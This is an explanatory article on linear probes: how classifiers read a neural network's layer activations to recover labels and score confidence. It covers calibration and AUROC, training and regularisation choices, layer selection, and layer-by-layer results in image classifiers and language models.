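# Linear probes: reading a neural network's layers and scoring its confidence

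## Layers, activations and confidence scores

A linear probe is a small linear classifier that predicts a label from the numbers inside a neural network. To make one, a researcher takes a trained network, called the base model, and freezes its weights. The researcher then runs labelled examples through it, records the output of one layer, and fits the classifier to those records.

Researchers have used probes to study two questions. The first is what a linear classifier can recover from a given layer, and how that changes from the network's input to its output. The second, more practical question is whether information read from the layers can help identify the network's wrong answers, since the network returns an answer for every input, whether or not it is correct.

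### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages. Each stage, or layer, takes a list of numbers and turns it into another list, and the next layer starts from there. If f₁ stands for the first layer and fₙ for the last, the whole network is a composition of functions:

F(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(…f₂(f₁(x))…))

The intermediate results are x₁ = f₁(x), x₂ = f₂(x₁), and so on for each later layer. Each is an activation, the vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. Activations change with each input, while the weights, which are the network's stored settings, stay fixed after training.

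The activation at a layer of an image classifier is a long vector whose length and layout change from one part of the network to another. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, at its input and after each of 16 blocks of layers. The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. By the middle blocks, the grid has shrunk to 14 by 14 positions, but each position holds 1,024 numbers, for a total of 200,704. The last block produces 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each, or 100,352 in all. The network computes one score per category from the last block's output.

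Activations are more regular in a transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, because all its activation vectors have the same length. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called an embedding. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the next stage as a stream, in which each token's vector passes up through a column of blocks, typically 12 to 96 or more. Each block adds something to the vector, computed from that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. This produces one activation vector per token at each layer.

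Each vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer of 2017. Two of the three models in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) have vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the third has vectors of 2,880. If the embeddings count as a layer, the three models have 33, 37 and 25 layers of activations. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,300 vectors in the 33-layer model, or about 13.5 million numbers.

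A basic probe takes a single vector as input, so researchers have to choose which one to give it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the vector of the final token, a natural choice for a model that works from left to right, since only the final position can draw on the whole text. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) instead uses a vector pooled over all the tokens of the response.

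### From a vector to a probability

The simplest way to turn a vector into a probability is logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a small case, a program that has to decide whether a film review is positive. They describe the review by six numbers: it contains 3 positive words, 2 negative words, the word "no" (1 for yes), 3 first- or second-person pronouns and no exclamation mark (0), and the logarithm of its length is 4.19. Each number has a weight, here 2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.7. Multiplying each number by its weight, adding up the products and adding a constant of 0.1 gives

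z = 7.5 − 10 − 1.2 + 1.5 + 0 + 2.93 + 0.1 = 0.83

The sum z is called the logit. It can be any number, so the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps it to a value between 0 and 1. For z = 0.83 the result is 0.70, a 70% probability that the review is positive. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label uses the same formula, with the 4,096 numbers of an activation vector in place of the six hand-picked ones.

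Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the labelled examples, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If the review is positive, the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. If it is negative, the classifier gave the true label a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the true label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

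With more than two classes, each class gets its own weights and its own logit, and the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and sum to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the six logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. Image classifiers end in a softmax over their categories, and language models end in a softmax over the tokens in their vocabulary.

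The largest of these probabilities, 0.74 in the example, is the softmax response. It is the default confidence score for a classifier because anyone who can see the output already has it. However, a network may not be right 74% of the time when it outputs 0.74.

### Where the tool came from

Researchers were fitting simple models to each layer of a network before the word "probe" was used for them. Around 2010, many believed that deep networks form better representations of a problem from one layer to the next, and Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011) tried to measure this improvement in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*. They used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and 10,000 small greyscale photographs. At each layer they compared every pair of images with a Gaussian kernel, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. From the table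 of similarities they extracted the leading principal components, the few directions that capture most of the variation, and fitted a linear model to the first *d* of them.

The number of components, *d*, limits complexity. A layer has made the task simple if it needs only a handful of components, rather than hundreds, to give a low error. In the trained networks, deeper layers gave lower errors with fewer components. The design of the network affected where this improvement happened. On the digits, a plain multilayer network separated the classes in its early layers, while a convolutional network, which is built to exploit the layout of images, separated them mostly in its last layers.

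Alain and Bengio removed the kernel step and fitted a linear classifier directly to the activations. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. Without the kernel, a probe's error measures linear separability, which is how well a flat boundary in activation space divides the classes. They found that separability rose with depth in the image classifiers they tested. They also pointed out that the labels need not be the ones the network was trained on, and much of the later use of probes depends on this.

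In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2019) wanted to catch a network's mistakes. Their examples were a diagnostic system that hands a doubtful case to a doctor and a self-driving car that slows down when its obstacle detector is unsure. They trained a meta-model, a second model that takes the outputs of probes along the base model and predicts whether the base model's answer is correct. They called this a white-box method because it uses the base model's inner activations. A black-box method has access only to the base model's outputs. The simplest example is the softmax response.

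Work on language models often skips the probes for individual classes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, for example, uses a logistic regression on one layer's activation vector to predict directly whether the model's answer is right. A probe trained to predict this is called a correctness probe.

### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two ways, and a score can have either virtue without the other. It can rank well, which means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Or it can be well calibrated, which means that of all the answers with a score near 0.8, about 80% are right. Suppose a model has answered five questions, three of them correctly:

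| Answer | Outcome | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | wrong | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| C | right | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| D | right | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| E | wrong | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. With so few answers, we can calculate it by counting pairs. The three right answers (A, C and D) and two wrong ones (B and E) make six pairs. A scores above both B and E, while C and D score above E but below B. The right answer therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect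 ranking would give 1.

Calibration looks worse, because the scores average 0.79 but only 60% of the answers are right, a gap of 19 points. Squaring every score, as in the last column, lowers the average to 0.64, within 4 points of the accuracy. The order of the five answers doesn't change, so AUROC is still 0.67. Any rescaling that keeps the order (a strictly monotone one) can improve or worsen calibration, but it leaves AUROC unchanged. If every answer scored 0.60, the scores would match the overall accuracy exactly but would be no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. All six pairs would be ties, each counting as half a win, so AUROC would be 0.5.

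Comparing the average score with the overall share of right answers is a crude test of calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. A more common measure is expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by score, finding the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

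*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example of two scores that rank forecasts almost equally well but differ in calibration. It compares a probe on a language model that makes forecasts with the probability the model states in its answer. Their AUROCs are almost the same, 0.756 and 0.758, but the calibration error is 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. Stated probabilities above 0.5 are too high. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44%. The probe would therefore be more useful to somebody betting on the forecasts, but would offer little advantage to somebody who only wanted to discard the least reliable tenth. Even the bettor might not need the probe, because the stated probabilities do rise with the true frequencies, and a monotone correction fitted on past forecasts could probably remove much of their error.

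Such corrections are routine, but Chen and colleagues point out that some can change the ranking. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, so it may tie two answers but never reverses their order. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, can reverse it, because the softmax response depends on every logit and not just the largest. For example, an input with logits 4, 0 and 0 has a softmax response of 0.965, and one with logits 3, 0 and −10 has a response of 0.953. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes the responses to 0.79 and 0.82, so the second input now has the higher score. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, AUROC stayed essentially the same after temperature scaling.

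An AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. If the pairs mix easy and hard questions, a score that only tracks difficulty will do well, because right answers are more common on easy questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* rules this out by comparing passed attempts only with failed attempts at the same problem. A score that only tracked the problem's difficulty would get 0.5 on that test.

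Which property matters depends on how the score is used. Chen and colleagues wanted to filter out doubtful cases, which only requires a score that ranks cases in the right order, so they chose AUROC as their main measure and did not require the score to be a probability. If a hospital requires a doctor to see every case with more than a 5% chance of error, the scores must also be calibrated, because the 5% threshold is a probability.

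## How a linear probe is trained

A researcher trains a probe on a table in which each row holds one example's activation vector from the base model and its label. Fitting the probe is quick. The researcher makes most of the decisions that affect the result before fitting, when choosing the labels and activations, or afterward, when choosing a layer and the test data.

### Labels and stored activations

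The label can be anything a researcher can determine for each example. Alain and Bengio used the image categories that their networks had learned to predict. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) labelled simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words as true or false. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) labelled English words by properties of their spelling, such as the last letter. For a correctness probe, the researcher must first collect the model's answers and mark each one right or wrong.

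A single marked answer can be a poor label because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) sampled ten answers per question and used the share of wrong ones as the label. Cross-entropy also works with fractions. If three answers in ten are wrong, the loss is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.3. Across five models and three sets of questions with short written answers, these labels raised the AUROC of their main probe in 13 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in the other two. On a multiple-choice test, however, AUROC for one of two models fell from 0.744 to 0.570.

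Because the base model is frozen, the researcher only has to run each example through it once, saving the activations. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk. Training a probe usually takes many passes over the data. With 100,000 images and 30 passes, running the network every time would take more than eight hours. Saving the activations would take 17 minutes, and reading them from disk 30 times would take another 8.

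Storing activations becomes a problem if a probe needs them for every token of a long text. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt fill about 8 gigabytes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in their chips' memory.

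Alain and Bengio also attached probes to networks that were still learning, to watch the layers develop. Neural networks learn by computing a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. If the probe's gradient flowed back into the network, it would change the weights of the layers below. Those layers would become better suited to the probe's task, and the probe would no longer measure what the network had learned by itself. Alain and Bengio prevented this by blocking the gradient with a standard software instruction. Their diagrams mark the block with the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction. A probe that learns from saved activations doesn't need this block, because it isn't connected to the network.

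### Wide layers and long texts

A probe has one weight per class for every activation in its input. A probe that sorts images into 1,000 classes from a middle block of ResNet-50, which has 200,704 activations, has about 200 million weights. Some early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, have a few million activations, and a single probe on one of them would need more storage than the whole network. A probe with that many weights can also memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it classifies new ones.

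Alain and Bengio reduced the number of activations differently in the two networks. In ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over the image grid, so a block with 14 by 14 positions and 1,024 channels gave 1,024 numbers. Pooling keeps whether a feature is present but discards where it is in the image. In Inception v3, they used the same 1,000 randomly chosen activations from each layer for every image. This treats layers unequally, since 1,000 is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but only 0.2% of one with 426,320. Some of the difference between two layers' probes may therefore come from the sampling. They admitted that they had no simple fair solution, though 13 of their 17 probes were on layers with more than 100,000 activations, which made most comparisons reasonable.

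In a transformer, each vector is a manageable size, but there is one for every token. To decide which token to read, Marks and Tegmark gave a language model a false statement, replaced the activation at one token and layer with the matching activation from a true statement, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "true". The replacement had a strong effect at the token that differed between the statements, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. They trained their probes on activations at the full stop. Activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

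The best position also depends on the label. Acharya and colleagues compared each probe with a baseline that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In predicting the last letter, a probe on the word's final token beat the baseline by 31 percentage points, while a probe on the average of all the word's tokens beat it by 18. The average worked better for predicting the first letter.

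If the relevant token could be anywhere, the probe has to combine all the tokens. Suppose it gives three tokens scores of −1, −1 and 3. The table shows the combined score under four pooling rules that Kramár and colleagues describe, both for this example and for one where 100 tokens scoring −1, instead of two, come before the 3.

| Pooling rule | Two tokens at −1, then 3 | 100 tokens at −1, then 3 |
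|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33 | −0.96 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Highest moving average | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Attention | 2.15 | −0.72 |

The moving average starts at zero, and at each token it becomes half the token's score plus half the previous average. Attention is a weighted mean whose weights also come from the activations. Besides the vector v that scores each token, the probe learns a second vector q that rates its relevance, and the pooled score is

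Σ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the activation at token j. In the table, the relevance q·hⱼ is 2 for the last token and 0 for the others, so the last token has 7.4 times the weight of any other. That is enough to dominate two tokens, but not a hundred.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they tested the probes on very long prompts, the mean probe missed 99% of the attacks and an attention probe missed 88%. The moving average probe missed only 2%, but it flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts because each extra harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. Their preferred design computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts.

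### Fitting the weights

Before fitting, researchers often standardise the activations. For each number in the vector, they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training examples only. This puts models and layers on a common scale. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance of about 0.01 per number in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Without rescaling, the same training settings would have very different effects on the two models.

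Too much rescaling can make a probe worse. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tried whitening, which removes the correlations between the numbers and gives every direction in activation space the same variance. Their probe's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. In a limited sample, the directions with the least variance contain mostly noise, which whitening amplifies.

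For several classes, the probe's prediction is

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation vector, W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. With two classes, only the difference between the two rows affects the result, so one weight vector w and one constant are enough. The prediction becomes σ(w·h + b), the formula of the film-review example.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average cross-entropy. This problem is convex, so the loss surface has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. For a single example from class 1, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which curves upwards everywhere as a function of the logit z. The logit is a linear function of the weights, so the loss also curves upwards, or is flat, as the weights move along any straight line. Averaging the losses over all the examples preserves this property. Adding a hidden layer to the probe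 breaks it, because the logit then involves products of weights from different layers.

Because training a linear probe is a convex problem, researchers can use probes to compare layers without worrying that a difference in accuracy comes from one probe getting stuck in a bad solution, as long as training ran for long enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and we have two examples from each class. The examples in class 1 have activations (3, 2) and (2, 1), and those in class 0 have activations (1, 2) and (0, 1).

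The simplest linear probe needs no iterative training. It averages the activations of each class and uses the difference between the two averages as its weight vector. Here the averages are (2.5, 1.5) for class 1 and (0.5, 1.5) for class 0, so the weight vector is (2, 0). Taking the dot product of each example with these weights gives scores of 6 and 4 for class 1 and 2 and 0 for class 0, so a threshold of 3 separates the classes.

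This probe gives no weight to the second activation, because its average is the same in both classes. But the two activations rise and fall together within each class, so a probe can use the second to subtract some of the variation in the first that has nothing to do with the class. Linear discriminant analysis does this with the direction Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary and move together within the classes.

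Every example differs from its class average by either (0.5, 0.5) or (−0.5, −0.5). Adding up the squares and products of these deviations, and dividing by two (four examples minus two estimated averages), gives a matrix whose four entries are all 0.5. This matrix has no inverse, because the examples don't vary at all across the diagonal. Shrinkage solves the problem by adding a small constant, λ, to the entries on the matrix's main diagonal. With λ = 0.5, which is the average within-class variance, these entries become 1, and we need the direction (v₁, v₂) that satisfies

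v₁ + 0.5v₂ = 2
0.5v₁ + v₂ = 0

The solution is (2.67, −1.33), which points the same way as (2, −1).

| Direction | Scores, class 1 | Scores, class 0 | Gap between averages | Deviation from class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6, 4 | 2, 0 | 4 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 4, 3 | 0, −1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The gap between the classes is the same, but the spread within them is half as large. Consider a new example at (2, 3), which lies on the line through the two class 0 examples. The difference of means gives it a score of 4, above the threshold of 3, and so puts it in class 1. The corrected direction gives it a score of 1, which is below the new halfway point of 1.5, so it is assigned to class 0.

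The constant λ controls how strong the correction is. As λ grows, the direction turns back towards the difference of means. As it approaches zero, the direction approaches (1, −1), which gives both class 1 examples a score of 1 and both class 0 examples a score of −1. The scores match this neatly only because the examples within each class don't vary across the diagonal, which could easily be an accident when there are only four examples.

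Real activations have the same problem, because the covariance matrix has thousands of rows and researchers often have fewer examples than that. Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ in three language models, using probes for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. AUROC on unseen examples was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average within-class variance. The plain difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89.

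Logistic regression often finds nearly the same direction as discriminant analysis. Given enough data, the two directions coincide if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), replacing one direction with the other changed the fit of the main analysis by less than 1%.

The difference of means is still useful. Marks and Tegmark point out that a corrected direction tilts away from the feature of interest to cancel out other features, which only helps if those features vary in the new data as they did in training. They therefore applied the correction only when they tested a probe on the dataset it came from. On other datasets, the plain difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression for their two larger models. Researchers also add the difference of means to a model's activations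 to change its behaviour. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that classified best had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means.

### Separable data and regularisation

The loss in logistic regression is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, but for the four examples above it has no minimum. With weights of (k, −k) and a constant of zero, the logit is k for class 1 and −k for class 0, and the loss for every example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ). That is 0.31 for k = 1, 0.0067 for k = 5 and 0.000045 for k = 10. The loss keeps falling as k increases but never reaches zero, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

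The same happens whenever a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly. The weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here that direction is (1, −1), which discriminant analysis also approaches as λ goes to zero. The probabilities become extreme even though the probe is trained on only four examples. At k = 10, it gives both class 1 examples a probability of 0.99995 of being in class 1.

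Perfect separation is common with activations because the vectors are long. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained each probe on 280 examples, with 3,584 or 4,096 activations per example. With that many more activations than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random.

The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Because the penalty grows with the weights, there is a single best solution. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights and also turns their direction towards the difference of means, much as a larger λ does in discriminant analysis. When the weights are close to zero, the probe gives every example nearly the same probability, and the loss falls fastest when the weights change along the difference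 of means.

Software packages often express the strength of the penalty as its inverse, C, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Lee and colleagues compared C = 1, a common default, with C = 0.001 on three models trained to follow instructions. The stronger penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. An even tighter restriction can help when there are very few labels. Lee and colleagues found that a probe limited to three directions did better than one that used the whole vector when they had 200 examples or fewer, but the full probe did better with 500 or more.

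### The mean shift and the rest of the signal

Lee and colleagues also measured how much of a probe's performance comes from the difference of means, which they call the mean shift. They wanted to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. They used three models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets of correct and hallucinated answers, which the models read but did not write. The probes used the activation at the last token. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

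| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Difference of means and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

A probe that uses one direction out of about 4,000 reaches 0.834, although that direction accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the activations. Regularised logistic regression adds 0.118, and discriminant analysis with shrinkage achieves 73% of that gain. Discriminant analysis uses only the class averages and the shared covariance, so most of the gain seems to come from subtracting variation unrelated to the label, as the second activation did in the worked example.

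The drop to 0.499 follows almost automatically from the method. Removing the difference of means gives the two classes the same average activation. The logistic loss is then lowest when all the weights are zero, so a linear probe has to fall to chance whatever else the activations contain. In the worked example, removing the first activation leaves the values 2 and 1 in both classes. The second activation can't separate the classes by itself, but it improved the probe when combined with the first. A linear probe therefore needs the difference of means, but the other directions still matter, as the rise from 0.834 to 0.952 shows.

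### Linear and non-linear probes

A probe can also be a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer of its own, which can draw curved boundaries. The curves made almost no difference on the activations that Lee and colleagues studied, where an MLP with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 AUROC of regularised logistic regression in all nine cases. Aiersilan found differences of at most 0.010 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these comparisons are uninformative because both probes scored 0.99 or more, leaving little room for a difference. The harder TruthfulQA questions are a better test, and on those the linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915 and the MLPs 0.908 to 0.925.

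A poorly tuned linear probe can make a non-linear one look better than it is. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-following models, an MLP scored 0.950, which was higher than a linear probe with the default penalty (0.935) but lower than one with a stronger penalty (0.957).

Non-linear probes are also less predictable, because training is no longer convex and the result depends on the random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 different starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This lowered a weighted error rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical starting point. The choice of design mattered more. A typical run of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe on the mean of all tokens. Most of these designs both use an MLP and pool the tokens differently from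 the linear probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curved boundaries.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev report much larger gains. They tried to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its answer would be wrong, and they say attention probes beat linear ones by up to 23.1 AUROC points (hundredths). In their tables, the largest gap between two probes with the same kind of labels is 22.4 points, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no questions. On their three main datasets, the largest gap is 18.3 points.

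This study differs from the near-ties mainly in which tokens the probes used. Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan each gave the linear probe and the MLP the same vector, from the end of a finished answer, so the probes could differ only in the shape of the decision boundary. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's linear probe used the average over all the tokens of the prompt, which often included a passage of background text. Their attention probe learned which tokens to emphasise, then applied ordinary logistic regression to the weighted average. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not include one.

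After the model has answered one of the yes-or-no questions, there is only one answer token to read, so attention has no other answer tokens to weight. In that setting, the two kinds of probe were within one point of each other in all four models, including the one with the 22.4-point gap before the answer. This suggests that the large gains come from finding the right tokens, and that a linear boundary is enough once the probe has them.

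Attention probes can also do worse than linear probes. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the attention probe for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.544 and the linear probe scored 0.569. On a multiple-choice test, the same model's attention probe scored exactly 0.500 and its linear probe scored 0.639. That 0.500 probably means that training failed and the probe gave every question the same output.

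### Choosing a layer and testing the probe

A researcher usually fits one probe per layer and then chooses which one to use. The best layer varies between models. On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues got the best results from layer 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. The safe procedure is to split the data into three parts: training data to fit the probes, validation data to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty, and test data to evaluate the chosen probe once.

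Choosing the layer on the test data makes the result look better than it is, because the best layer's score is partly due to luck on those examples. Suppose a model has 33 layers, none of which contains any information about the label, and the test set has 80 examples. Each probe would be right about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. If the layers' results were independent, the best of the 33 would average about 62%.

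In practice the bias is much smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes make many of the same mistakes. Acharya and colleagues measured it with 12 layers per model and about 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part by the layer's accuracy on the other two. Picking the highest accuracy over all the layers instead raised the result by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues chose layers by cross-validation within the training data and found a bias of at most 0.010 AUROC compared with a stricter procedure.

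A bias of that size is harmless when one probe scores 0.95 and its competitor 0.60, but it is as large as many of the differences that papers report between probe designs. Aiersilan reports the AUROC of the layer that scored best on the test data, with about 80 test examples per dataset. The differences between linear probes and MLPs are all 0.010 or less, which is too small to show that either is better. Lee and colleagues' score of 0.952 also uses the best layer in each case. A probe on the middle layer, which needs no search, scored 0.941, and one on the last layer scored 0.918.

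Another solution is to fix the layer before looking at any results. Sadeghi and Becker did this, reading each model at about 44% of its depth. When they later tried ten depths, their chosen layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best one in every model, averaged over the concepts they tested.

The test examples also must not overlap with the training examples in ways that let a probe succeed by memorisation. A probe for a word's last letter, for example, can memorise the answer for any word that appears in both sets. Acharya and colleagues therefore kept all the examples of a word in the same part of the data. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because two different words can end in the same token, and a probe may recognise that token instead of detecting the spelling.

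## What probes show from layer to layer

With a probe for every layer, a researcher can plot accuracy against depth to get the network's depth profile for the chosen label. In the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, accuracy rose almost steadily from the input to the output, even though no layer can contain more information about the label than the layer before it.

### Information and linear readability

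The limit on information is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If a network computes the activations h₂ from h₁ and nothing else, then for any label Y

I(h₂; Y) ≤ I(h₁; Y)

Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion in the savannah. The answer to whether it shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already contain it. The same file printed as hexadecimal digits contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person who needed to run from the lion could only use the picture.

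A linear probe has similar limits, because it can only add up weighted activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and the label is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the four combinations are equally likely, the activations carry one bit about the label, since they determine it completely. But both classes have the same average activation, (0.5, 0.5), and a linear probe needs the averages to differ, so the best it can do is give every example a probability of 0.5.

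Now suppose the next layer computes s = a + b and t = max(0, a + b − 1). The second is a ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero when its input is negative.

| a, b | Label | s | t | s − 2t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A probe with weights of 1 and −2 now separates the classes perfectly. Yet the new layer contains less information in total, 1.5 bits compared with 2 in the layer before, because it no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). It still contains one bit of information about the label, but a linear probe can now extract more of it.

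Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this amount a formal definition. It depends on a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the reader may use. Each predictor f gives a probability distribution f[h] for the label after seeing the activations h, and a distribution f[∅] when it sees nothing. The usable information is

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

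where H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average of −log f[h](Y) that any predictor in V can approach, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for f[∅]. If V is the set of linear probes, H_V(Y | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that a linear probe can reach, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the cross-entropy from always predicting the overall class frequencies. With logarithms to base 2, the XOR example has 1 − 1 = 0 bits of usable information in the first layer and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second. The family must also let a predictor ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative.

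If the family of predictors V contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information and obeys the data processing inequality. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so both versions contain the same information about the sender's plans, but a language-processing program could predict far more from the plain text. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't violate the inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

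Usable information about a label can also rise or fall from layer to layer while the total information about it stays the same. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), activations that encode a label in a highly non-linear form may have high mutual information with it but little usable information.

The inequality also applies only to whole layers. Most probes on language models read the vector of a single token, and a transformer copies information from earlier tokens into that vector. Even the mutual information between that vector and the label can therefore increase with depth.

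### Image classifiers

Alain and Bengio's most detailed layer-by-layer results are for ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet photographs. The probes' error on validation images fell from 0.94 after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers to 0.31 after the last.

| Channels | Blocks | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1–3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 4–7 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
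| 1,024 | 8–13 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 2,048 | 14–16 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8. Each probe read one pooled number per channel, so the later probes had more inputs, which may explain part of the improvement. Extra inputs can't explain all of it, since the error fell by 0.26 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels. The probe on the raw image had an error of 0.99, but that figure is harder to compare with the others. If Alain and Bengio pooled the pixels in the same way, that probe received only the average amounts of red, green and blue.

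Inception v3 showed the same gradual improvement after about two weeks of training. Both networks end in a linear classifier, so the training loss directly pushes the final activations towards linear separability, but it doesn't do this directly for earlier layers. Alain and Bengio considered separability in those layers a by-product of training and found its regularity surprising enough to deserve further study.

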